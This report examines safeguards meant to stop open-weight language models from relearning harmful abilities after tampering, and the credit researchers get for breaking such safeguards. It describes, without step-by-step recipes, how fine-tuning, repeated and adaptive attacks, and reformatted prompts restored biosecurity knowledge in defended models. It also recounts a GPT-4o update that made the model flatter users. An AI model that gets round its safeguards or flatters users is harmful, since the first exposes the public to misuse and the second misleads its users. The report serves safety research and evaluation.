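# Incentives, Credit and Disclosure for Breaking the Safeguards of Released AI Models

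## Tamper-resistant safeguards and what it means to break one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers and researchers try to build tamper-resistant safeguards into these models, which are protections meant to survive deliberate changes to the weights. For example, a safeguard might be meant to keep a model refusing to help with a biological weapon, or lacking the relevant knowledge, even after someone tries to retrain it. No existing method is provably secure against a determined attacker, so confidence in a safeguard has to come from people who try to defeat it and report what happened. It therefore matters what those people gain or lose by trying, who pays for the work, and what they should do if they succeed when copies of the model are already on other people's machines.

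The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are a typical open-weight release. Their license allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. They run on hardware that the user controls, and OpenAI receives none of the data entered into a self-hosted copy unless the user shares it.

### Why the protection has to sit in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use separate programs to screen requests and answers, and its staff can watch for misuse and close accounts. These protections don't carry over to a released model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such external tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that limits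 on who gets access also fail, since the weights are by definition available to everyone.

The remaining place for a safeguard is the model itself. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, easily undoes ordinary refusal training. Each step of fine-tuning shifts the weights slightly toward the answers in the examples, and a few steps on the wrong examples can be enough to undo it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

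Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against this, but many are no use for released weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, sorts the defenses by when they act: before release, during later fine-tuning, or as a repair afterwards. The last two need a company that controls the fine-tuning. No company controls the fine-tuning of a downloaded model, so the only defenses an attacker faces are those the developer applied before release.

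### TAR: training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) as the first safeguard for large language models with strong robustness to a wide range of tampering attacks. TAR, the recurring example in this literature, simulates tampering attacks during training.

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering at all. Then a loop begins. In each round a simulated attacker takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for a short stretch to get the forbidden material back. The procedure measures how safe the attacked version still is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked version will come out safer. Written out, training looks for weights θ that minimize

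a · T(attack(θ)) + b · R(θ)

where T is a penalty for unsafe behavior after the attack, averaged over many simulated attacks, R is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two. Working out exactly how a change in θ would alter the end point of a whole attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack's effect as a fixed offset from the starting weights and works from there.

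The choice of T mattered a good deal. Rewarding the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible taught it to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain about the forbidden material worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout the attack. Mazeika (2024), a co-author, said in a talk on the paper that it was "crazy and surprising" to see the method work on large language models.

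The headline claim is that attackers cannot remove the safeguard "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The threat model behind it has four parts:

- The attacker has the weights and may change them freely.
- The attacker works within "reasonable compute limits", for which the paper gives 500 steps as an example.
- The attacker uses fine-tuning only. Jailbreaks, which are cleverly worded requests to an unmodified model, are out of scope.
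- The attacker does not spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model in the first place, because someone with that budget could train a model with no safeguards at all.

Within these limits, the reported results for hazardous knowledge look good. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise, on which guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% across 26 different attacks. With an earlier method, RMU, the score rose from 31.2% before attack to 64.9% after. TAR also lowered scores on questions about harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who has to compete on capability.

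The same paper reports only a small gain for refusals, as opposed to knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the same model with standard refusal training. The figures are also averages over attacks, so they understate the risk from an attacker who tries several and keeps the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up unevenly against lighter forms of fine-tuning and some settings unlike those in its training, and they expected later work to fix this easily. Outside researchers found the weakness more serious. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the biosecurity knowledge in well under 500 steps.

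### What counts as a break

It is easy to make a model say alarming things and call its safeguard broken. A stricter definition asks for three conditions together:

1. The harmful ability, or the willingness to comply with harmful requests, returns.
2. The model remains useful.
3. The attacker stays inside the limits that the safeguard's authors claimed.

The second condition exists because crude tampering can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but can carry out none of them. When Hossain and colleagues put no limit on the loss of general ability in their tests, some models looked very harmful on the usual score but were too degraded to be of much practical help. They therefore count only attacks that lower the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth. The cutoff is a convention, and raising it to a fifth made several models look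 worse. A defense must also keep the model useful, since, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, overwriting a model with random noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant.

There is less agreement on how much capability must return to meet the first condition. The natural comparison is with the same model without the safeguard. If the undefended model answers 70% of the questions and the attacked one answers 65%, little of the protection is left. If the attacked model answers 40%, people could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguard is broken, especially if the defense paper set no failure threshold in advance.

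The third condition causes the most trouble in practice. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of them with added defenses, and found that each was vulnerable to at least one attack that left most of its abilities intact. This is strong evidence about open-weight models in general, but it doesn't necessarily count as a break of each defense, because the attacks included direct interference with a model's internal representations, and TAR, for example, was only claimed to withstand fine-tuning. An attacker can also get around a safeguard by giving the model the information it lacks. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats answered questions on them well once it was given a suitable textbook or paper. The model then has the harmful ability without any change to its weights, so a claim about fine-tuning still stands,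 though that does little to protect the public.

Vague limits make it worse. The gap between "hundreds of steps" and "a significant fraction" of the original training cost is very wide, and an attack that takes 3,000 steps falls inside it. A defender can correctly call that attack out of scope, and a breaker can correctly answer that it cost almost nothing.

### A claim about cost

The claim that a safeguard "resists N steps of fine-tuning" describes how much work an attacker must do to remove it, not a limit on what he can do. Casper and colleagues state that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a practical defense can at best make this "sufficiently onerous".

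Rosati and colleagues build the same idea into their definition, on which safety against retraining means raising the number of steps that harmful fine-tuning needs. Their mathematics shows where the steps come from. Fine-tuning moves downhill on a surface that represents the model's error, and the more sharply this surface curves, the smaller each step must be to avoid overshooting. In the best case for the attacker, a smooth bowl-shaped surface and the fastest method of its class, coming within ε of the lowest error takes roughly

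√(2Ld² / ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and L measures the sharpest curvature. Multiply L by a hundred and the attacker needs about ten times as many steps. The authors give a procedure that raises L without changing the model's answers, and then prove its limit. An attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The result covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing the attacker down, theirs included.

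A step count also measures resistance only to the attack that produced it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that two models can behave identically and still differ in how fast a given attack works on them, purely because of how their weights encode the behavior. By re-encoding an ordinary model, the paper reproduced with little effort the apparent resistance of one whose developers had kept dangerous material out of its training data. This suggests that such filtering may add little or no resistance of its own, though the result is recent and covers one set of models. Even so, a slow attack seems to prove little unless there is reason to think that no faster one exists.

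Casper and colleagues observe that papers on tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result that has held up under testing by other people is several hundred steps. One step usually processes several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. It may also not matter much, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether suitable training data is hard enough to find to be a barrier of its own.

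A safeguard can be worth adding even if it makes an attack only modestly harder. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing things down helps, from motivated attackers with skill and a budget, against whom it helps much less. But when the weights are public, only the first attacker has to break the safeguard, because he can upload the modified model for others to download.

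### Patching a hosted model, releasing an open one

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. The first was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything, and none of them could keep the faulty version.

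The second release was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Even if OpenAI published a better version, every existing copy would keep working as before. When it released the models, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

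The comparison between GPT-4o and gpt-oss is imperfect. The GPT-4o problem came from a bad update, not a broken safeguard, and Casper and colleagues report no discovery about gpt-oss that would have called for a recall. The relevant difference between the models is the remedy available if one were needed.

OpenAI responded by testing its model before release on the assumption that someone would remove its refusals. Its staff adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and an internal safety group concluded that even the altered model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. Unlike TAR's, this assurance rests on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

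### Who has a stake

A break of a released model touches six parties, and one organization can be several of them at once.

- The defense author proposes the safeguard and sets the limits of the claim. This person is usually also its first attacker, as the 26 attacks on TAR show, and has less reason than anybody to keep going once those attacks fail.
- The breaker shows that the claim is false. For a released model this takes a download and some computing time, with no special access from the developer.
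- The developer trains and releases the model and decides how far to lean on a safeguard, its own or someone else's. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American-style tort law could hold a developer liable if malicious actors can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm.
- The hosting platform distributes the original and its modified descendants. It can take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but it cannot reach copies that people already have. Casper and colleagues note that platforms of this kind struggle even to identify the models that violate their rules.
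- The downstream user builds products on the model and may be counting on a safeguard that has already failed. Such users can also destroy one by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals too.
- The public gets the benefits of open models, among them cheaper tools and a good deal of independent safety research, and bears the harm if a safeguard fails. It has no seat in any of the decisions above.

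## Academic credit for proposing and for breaking a defense

Of these parties, the breaker has the least obvious reason to take part. Breaking someone else's safeguard takes skill and time that the breaker could spend on their own project, and a university researcher's reward is mostly academic credit, meaning accepted papers, citations, and the jobs and grants that follow from them. One view is that this credit goes to people who propose defenses, and that testing a defense hard earns very little. Another is that the field rewards attacks too much.

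Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, an older problem than tamper resistance. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, such as a stop sign with a sticker that makes a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have been proposing defenses for about a decade, and a small number of people have repeatedly broken them.

### The author who tests too well

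Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, spent two months with three co-authors attacking thirteen such defenses from the previous two years. All thirteen fell, as Carlini (2020) reported in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*

Carlini had expected the thirteen newer defenses to be better. Two years earlier, he and two colleagues had examined the defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, and found that most did nothing for robustness. They only made the model harder for standard attack methods to search, and slightly modified methods broke them. The thirteen newer defenses failed in basically the same way, although their authors had argued at length that they didn't have this flaw. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense using knowledge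 of how it works, but the attacks were too weak to find the problem. Carlini and his co-authors had picked defenses that looked interesting, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

Part of his explanation is that strong attacks are hard to design, especially for people who trained in machine learning and not in security. Reviewers who can recognize a weak attack are also scarce. The three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had each just received between 50 and 100 defenses to review. If a conference received 75 and each had a 5% chance of getting no qualified reviewer, about four would get no expert check, and the chance that all 75 got one would be about 2%.

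Academic credit also discourages researchers from thoroughly attacking their own defenses. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences don't accept negative results. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately running a bad test, but good attacks take time and nobody requires them.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the pull is. Suppose that weak testing finds nothing wrong with a new defense, and the paper then has a 25% chance of acceptance. Thorough testing sinks the defense four times in five. The fifth time, the defense survives and the paper has the same 25% chance, so the chance of a publication is

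0.2 × 25% = 5%

The author who tests thoroughly has a fifth of the chance and has done more work for it.

Rewarding good tests doesn't fix this. If reviewers accepted every defense that survived thorough testing, the author's chance would rise to 20%, which is still less than 25%. The loss comes from the four defenses in five that sink, so those have to earn something too. If a conference accepted a report of a sunk defense with probability n, thorough testing would break even when

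5% + 0.8n = 25%

which gives n = 25%. In this example an honest failure needs the same chance of publication as an apparent success. The next section takes up proposals of that kind.

Fear of exposure doesn't help much either. Suppose that an outsider later breaks a flawed defense with probability b, and that its author then loses a share c of the credit for the paper. Four in five of the weakly tested defenses have a flaw to find, so weak testing is worth

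25% × (1 − 0.8bc)

of a paper. This falls to 5% only when b and c both equal 1, that is, when exposure is certain and wipes out all the credit. Real authors also care about being right, and about what colleagues think of them, so the example overstates the temptation. It does show why a few outside breaks a year are unlikely to change how people test.

Carlini also complains that, as far as he can tell, reviewers accept a defense only if its paper claims that it works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that they reject good papers with narrower claims. This is a bad incentive for tamper resistance, because a narrow claim with exact limits is the kind that other people can test.

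### One defense, three one-line breaks

An outsider who breaks someone else's defense doesn't lose a paper, but may not get much of a paper out of it either. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense that reviewers had accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the top conferences in computer security.

The defense was meant to protect an image classifier. The paper describing it claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits, even if an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No classifier can do this, because no pixel starts more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale, so the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray. A program choosing among ten digits will then be right about one time in ten. The paper also reported higher accuracy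 under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%), which should have warned the reviewers that the attacks were not working.

Carlini changed one line of the authors' code, and accuracy fell to zero. The authors replied with a new component that their paper had not described. He broke that by changing one line as well. They said a further fix existed. Over six weeks he emailed them six times for the details and asked the conference's program chairs to help, without result. He then published his post. New code arrived a few weeks later with much larger changes, and he broke it a third time by disabling one line.

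In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said the break itself took "an hour or 2". He described the work as going through a list of known failures until one fits, and said it produced no new science. In the post he calls his first attack "so simple so as to be entirely uninteresting". Anyone considering the defense would want to know about the attack, but reviewers who look for novelty would find little in it to reward. He also said in the interview that the people who know how easy such breaks are will not write the papers saying so.

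The rest of the work took far longer than the attack. Several people Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publishing the post, and he did not expect it to win him any friends.

He also made a standing offer to buy dinner, at the next conference they both attend, for anyone who breaks a defense against adversarial examples and sends him the attack before he posts his own. The defense must be newly accepted at one of four top security conferences. A break of TAR wouldn't qualify, because TAR is a different kind of defense and appeared at a machine learning conference, though he says he would enjoy hearing about other breaks anyway. The dinner suggests that the field itself offered little reward for breaking defenses in 2024. Cash rewards come later in this report.

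Carlini estimates that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break these defenses, and he finds it strange that dozens of them aren't racing to do it. Low credit is one possible explanation. He also told Cognitive Revolution that he enjoys this work and gets to it before other people do, so others may leave it to him. Researchers may also have lost interest in protecting image classifiers now that language models matter more.

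His own career is evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, since it suggests that a person can do well by breaking defenses. At the time of the interview he held a research job at Google DeepMind, and he thought he had probably co-authored breaks of more image-classifier defenses than everyone else combined. But the interviewer had counted 21 papers under his name for 2024, and he himself estimated that perhaps two of them were mainly about breaking particular defenses. Most of the others dealt with more general questions, such as how vulnerable real systems are or how much neural networks reveal about their training data.

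### The case that attacks get too much credit

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the imbalance instead favors attack research. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 long reviews of AI security topics by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang then counted papers in 21 more surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 2.15 to 1 on average.

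The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on where they appeared. In the 16 reviews, security venues account for 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, or 2.10 to 1. AI venues are close to even, with 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers.

| Venue | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
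| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Zhang thinks incentives produce this pattern, for several reasons. To publish an attack, a researcher needs to find only one new way to make a system fail, and each new model or product provides new targets. An attack paper succeeds if the attack works once, perhaps against one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and attackers without making the model slower or less useful.

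Credit for a defense is less secure than credit for an attack. Someone may break the defense a year later and show that the paper's central claim was false, whereas a demonstrated attack remains a discovery about how systems fail even after developers fix the problem. Universities are also better placed to attack than to defend. A university lab can show that a system is vulnerable, but protecting it may take new hardware or years of maintenance, which is work for a company.

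Zhang does not want fewer attack papers and considers two opposing arguments. The first is that an immature field should perhaps study failures before it tries to prevent them. Zhang replies that the gap between attack and defense papers opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, when it should have been closing if early exploration were the cause. The second is that good defenses exist but companies do not publish them. Zhang concedes that this may be true in some areas. If it is, part of the gap is not evidence about incentives.

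Zhang and Carlini both think that reviewers want a great deal from a defense paper. They seem to disagree about whether reviewers get it, since Zhang describes a standard that few defenses can meet and Carlini describes impossible results passing review. They can both be right if reviewers ask for sweeping claims but lack the time or skill to check them. Such a system would favor overconfident authors over honest ones with modest defenses.

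### What paper counts leave out

Zhang carefully describes what 16 reviews cite, but the figures are much weaker evidence about reward. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews reflect how reviewers curate a field, not everything the field produced.

Zhang's figures show more attack citations than defense citations, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which topics happened to have a recent review. Added up review by review, with duplicates left in, the totals are 787 attack citations and 563 defense citations. A single review, on attacks that treat the model as a sealed box, supplies 172 of the attack papers and five of the defense papers. Without it, attacks still lead 615 to 558, but most of the gap is gone. Dropping a review of mathematically certified defenses instead (19 attack papers, 162 defense papers) widens the lead to 768 to 401, nearly two to one.

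A count of published papers also doesn't give the acceptance rate. In an invented example, a conference receives 100 defense papers and accepts 20, and receives 15 attack papers and accepts 9. It publishes fewer than half as many attacks as defenses, although an attack paper had three times the chance of getting in. NeurIPS's ratio of 0.82 could come from reviewers who prefer defenses or from a large number of submitted defenses, like the one Carlini described, and only the submission figures could show which.

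The counts also don't measure reward for effort. Carlini and his three co-authors put at most eight person-months into their attacks and got one paper from them. The defense author he imagines also gets at most one paper, from six months of work. On those rough figures, both sides get about the same credit for their time. But the attackers got less credit per defense, because they put thirteen refutations into a single paper. Grouping them was probably sensible, since one more break of a familiar kind has little chance of being published on its own.

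The largest problem here is that Zhang's "attack" category is broad. It includes papers on stealing a model, working out whose data it was trained on, and fooling face recognition. Few of the papers in it refute a published defense.

Breaking a product that people use affects its customers, and readers can see why the result matters without knowing anything about the protection. The finding is also a surprise if the developer believed the product was safe. Breaking an academic defense usually involves a test model with few users, and specialists may have expected the defense to fail. The field could easily give too much credit for breaking products and too little for breaking academic defenses, in which case Zhang and Carlini would both be right.

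Safeguards like TAR are so far mostly academic defenses. If a developer relied on one to protect a popular open-weight model, breaking it would attract much more attention.

### TAR and its critique at the same conference

Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR at ICLR in April 2025. The most thorough critique of it appeared at the same conference. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defense that tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. The team of ten came from Princeton and Google and included Carlini. He told Cognitive Revolution in an interview that students did the technical work, which took considerable effort because many of the techniques were new.

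Qi and colleagues chose these two defenses because the researchers who proposed them had clearly defined the threat model and stated what would count as failure. Those researchers deserve credit for that clarity, but instead it made their claims the easiest to refute.

The critique kept to the original threat models, in which the attacker uses only fine-tuning. For TAR, it used the weights the defenders had released, defaulting to the newer of two versions at their request.

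Repeating the original attacks was enough to break TAR. Qi and colleagues took three of the fine-tuning attacks from the TAR paper, ran the original code, and repeated each attack five times with different random choices. The TAR paper's results fell within the range of these runs, so the defenders had reported real results. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run, and in the best of the five runs, each attack brought the model above 60% on the biosecurity questions, close to the undefended model's score.

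The original tests of RepNoise involved no randomness. With random variation added, the worst of five runs under some settings left the model about as harmful as it would have been without the defense.

Small changes to the fine-tuning procedure made the attacks on TAR more reliable. Qi and colleagues concluded that when TAR worked, much of its resistance may have come from instability at the very start of fine-tuning. An adaptive attack that avoided this instability consistently recovered most of the lost knowledge.

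Other results cast doubt on whether the defenses had removed the knowledge at all. Fine-tuning TAR on data that contained none of the forbidden content largely restored its biosecurity score, and fine-tuning RepNoise on a small set of harmless examples had much the same effect. In TAR's first version, putting the questions into an ordinary chat format raised the score from about 25% to above 45%, with no change to the weights. TAR's developers had meanwhile found a problem in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness.

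However, the second version often answered innocent questions about biology with nonsense. It solved 4.8% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and scored 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to weapons, with the rate on one test rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. An author has little reason to look for such side effects, since each one makes the paper harder to publish.

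Qi and colleagues also criticize how the TAR paper summarizes its results. The version they examined averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same basic attack on the same data with different settings. The only two attacks that used a lighter form of fine-tuning got past the safeguard, as the paper had reported, but they made up just one fourteenth of the average.

ICLR therefore gave the defense and the refutation the same formal credit, one conference paper each, which is good evidence that breaks can be published. But the critique also covered two defenses and drew general lessons about testing, and its authors wrote that their point was not to single out these methods. It's hard to know whether ICLR would have accepted a shorter paper showing only that TAR fails if one repeats the attack a few times, although that finding would have mattered most to a developer considering TAR.

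A later attack paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), also proposes a defense. Without any fine-tuning, its attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from the BeaverTails test set from 2% to 73% against a defense named SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. The TAR result is not strictly a break, because it falls outside TAR's threat model. Attack work can also earn credit as a graduate thesis, as with Sarah Zhang's *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at MIT.

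### Benchmarks as a way to get credit for testing

Researchers can also publish failures through a benchmark. *TamperBench*, which appeared at a large data-mining conference in 2026, compared 21 models under nine kinds of attack. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while staying within their limit on lost ability. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it helps with harmful requests.

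TAR, one of the five added defenses, lowered the worst score of the Llama model it protected by 0.12. But even before any attack, TAR had reduced the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR did make the model partly resistant, but few people would choose to use a model that performs this poorly.

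The benchmark was publishable whether the defenses held or failed. This matters because people who try to break defenses have a bias too. Someone whose attack fails also has a negative result, which gives him a reason to run the defense carelessly or choose conditions that favor the attack. Zhang cites reviews that found cherry-picked threat models and weak controls in attack papers.

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues checked for part of this problem by training defenses into models themselves. With the default settings from the original papers, the defenses mostly failed. The researchers then tuned two of them to each model. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one tuned defense, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The defenders thus had a fair complaint about default settings, but tuning made almost no difference against a full-strength attack.

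A shared toolkit also makes thorough testing easier. It doesn't change what an author gains or loses when a defense fails, but authors can no longer say that good attacks are too much work, and reviewers can ask for the test results.

### Credit after the break

The claims for TAR became more modest. Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the abstract published at ICLR, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". They first posted the paper in August 2024 and posted a revised version in February 2025, after the critique had come out. The timing is consistent with a correction in response to the critique but doesn't prove it, since they were also revising their method for other reasons. Relations between the critics and the defenders appear to have been good. Qi and colleagues checked with both defense teams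 that they had implemented the methods correctly, and they thank several team members for comments on the draft.

Some later papers on defenses do acknowledge the breaks. Before presenting their own defense, Kuo and colleagues write that earlier research had shown models with these safeguards to be vulnerable to trivial adjustments in fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues mention overturned conclusions as a reason for building a benchmark. Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later co-wrote the 2026 paper on the limits of defenses that slow an attacker down. All of these researchers were attacking defenses as well as building or testing them, so they were the most likely to know about the critique, and their papers are weak evidence of what defense authors usually do.

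Citation counts don't help much in judging who got the credit, because a paper that breaks TAR adds to TAR's count just as a paper that adopts it does. The claim about hundreds of steps appears in the conference's listing for TAR, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* is on a separate page, so a reader who finds only the TAR page would have no reason to look for the other.

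## Publishing refutations: tracks, review rules and shared authorship

The conference page for a refuted paper normally doesn't mention the refutation. A journal can print a correction or force a retraction, but the large machine learning conferences generally have no board with the power to remove a flawed paper and no standard place to attach a correction. The refuted paper's authors decide what happens after a refutation. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), published in the NeurIPS track for position papers, proposes that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track to fill this gap.

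### How the proposed track would work

Researchers could submit critiques of influential papers, including their own. The critiques would go through peer review on the conference's usual timetable, probably as a pilot at first, and accepted ones would carry the same prestige as other conference papers. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still not support the paper's conclusion. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's results were of this kind.

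The criticized authors would take part, though the proposal doesn't settle their exact role. Reviewers might check that these authors know about the objections and have had a fair chance to answer them. The authors could also publish a response, as they can in many journals. Anonymous review may not work, since the evidence will sometimes include a public exchange between the two sides.

Reviewers would judge a critique on four criteria:

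- It must be correct, with evidence that reviewers can assess for themselves.
- It must be substantive, which means that it deals with a central claim or method and not with minor details or who deserves credit for an idea.
- It must be constructive, professional in tone and about the research, not the people.
- It must be significant, given how influential the target is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

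The significance criterion is a poor fit for safeguards. A little-cited defense may protect a model that millions of people download, and a break that specialists expected changes few beliefs. Reviewers could reject a paper reporting such a break for much the same reason they would now. For released models, the number of people relying on a safeguard would be a better measure of importance than the number of papers citing it.

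A critic also needs a definite claim to refute. The paper on InstaHide, a privacy method, called it private without saying what that meant. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's objection that no paper could ever claim to break InstaHide, because "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break". A refutations track on its own would therefore expose only the defenders who state exact limits. Conferences could fix this with fairly little effort by requiring every defense paper to state its threat model and the result that would count as failure.

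### How good the evidence is

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques published outside the big conferences go unnoticed. The only number they give is for a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples. The critique appeared in Distill, a smaller online journal, and has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes. But a paper that starts a line of research nearly always gets more citations than a reply to it. It would be more useful to compare the critique with replies published at a big conference, which they don't do.

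They also describe a researcher who noticed that the paper introducing a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned competing method. The researcher said publicly that the field would not value a publication about this, and never documented the error outside Twitter. This is one person's account, but it is more direct evidence about credit than a citation count because the researcher stated the reason.

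ICLR lets researchers comment publicly on submissions, and in a third case Schaeffer used a comment to argue that a submission had suppressed contradictory evidence. The official handling the paper rejected it but was overruled, and ICLR gave the paper a spotlight. This account comes from Schaeffer, who took part in the dispute.

The proposal acknowledges that some of its observations come from "community anecdotes and personal experience", because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce, and that each story probably has another side. Several of its authors also write refutations, so they would benefit from the track. The evidence is enough to show that some valid criticism never reaches the published literature, but not how much.

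### Objections to a separate track

One objection is that the main tracks already publish important refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning, found that many of the claimed improvements were not real, and won an award. They reply that critiques are harder to get through review, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it. The critique of TAR at ICLR also supports the objection, but both papers cover several methods, so their success is weak evidence about the chances of a paper that breaks a single defense.

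Refutations can also be wrong. Researchers who tested a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose to address this risk with strict review, possibly several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers, and a special role for the original paper's authors. These steps take time, during which people go on using a defense that may not work.

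Critics might also use the track to campaign against individuals or to pick at small errors in famous papers. The reply is that reviewers would reject such submissions under the four criteria. That seems adequate for the papers themselves, though reviewers cannot control how people use an accepted refutation on social media.

The proposal covers the burden on reviewers in less detail, and it cites a count of more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. A refutation should be easier to review than a defense, because the reviewer has to check one flaw that someone else has documented rather than search for any flaw within a few weeks. The work would still fall on the few people who understand attacks.

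### What conferences had adopted by October 2026

None of the three conferences appears to have opened a track for refutations. ICLR's 2027 call has no separate category for them, and the calls ICML lists for 2026 include papers, position papers, tutorials and workshops but no critiques. NeurIPS has come closest, with three partial substitutes at its December 2026 conference.

| Route at NeurIPS 2026 | What a submission needs | Where it appears |
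|---|---|---|
| Main track, "Negative Results" type | A surprising result that changes how people approach an important question | NeurIPS proceedings |
| Evaluations & Datasets track | A rigorous study of how people test AI systems, which may be an audit of earlier tests | NeurIPS proceedings |
| Reproducibility track | A study of claims published since 2025, already accepted by the journal TMLR | TMLR, with a presentation at NeurIPS |

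NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples of "Negative Results" papers. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations of why neural networks generalize don't work. Both overturned widely held ideas. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its guidelines that the result must be unexpected, and that a negative result about something few people need is not significant. Authors don't have to offer a fix, which helps people who break defenses, but breaking one more defense will rarely count as unexpected.

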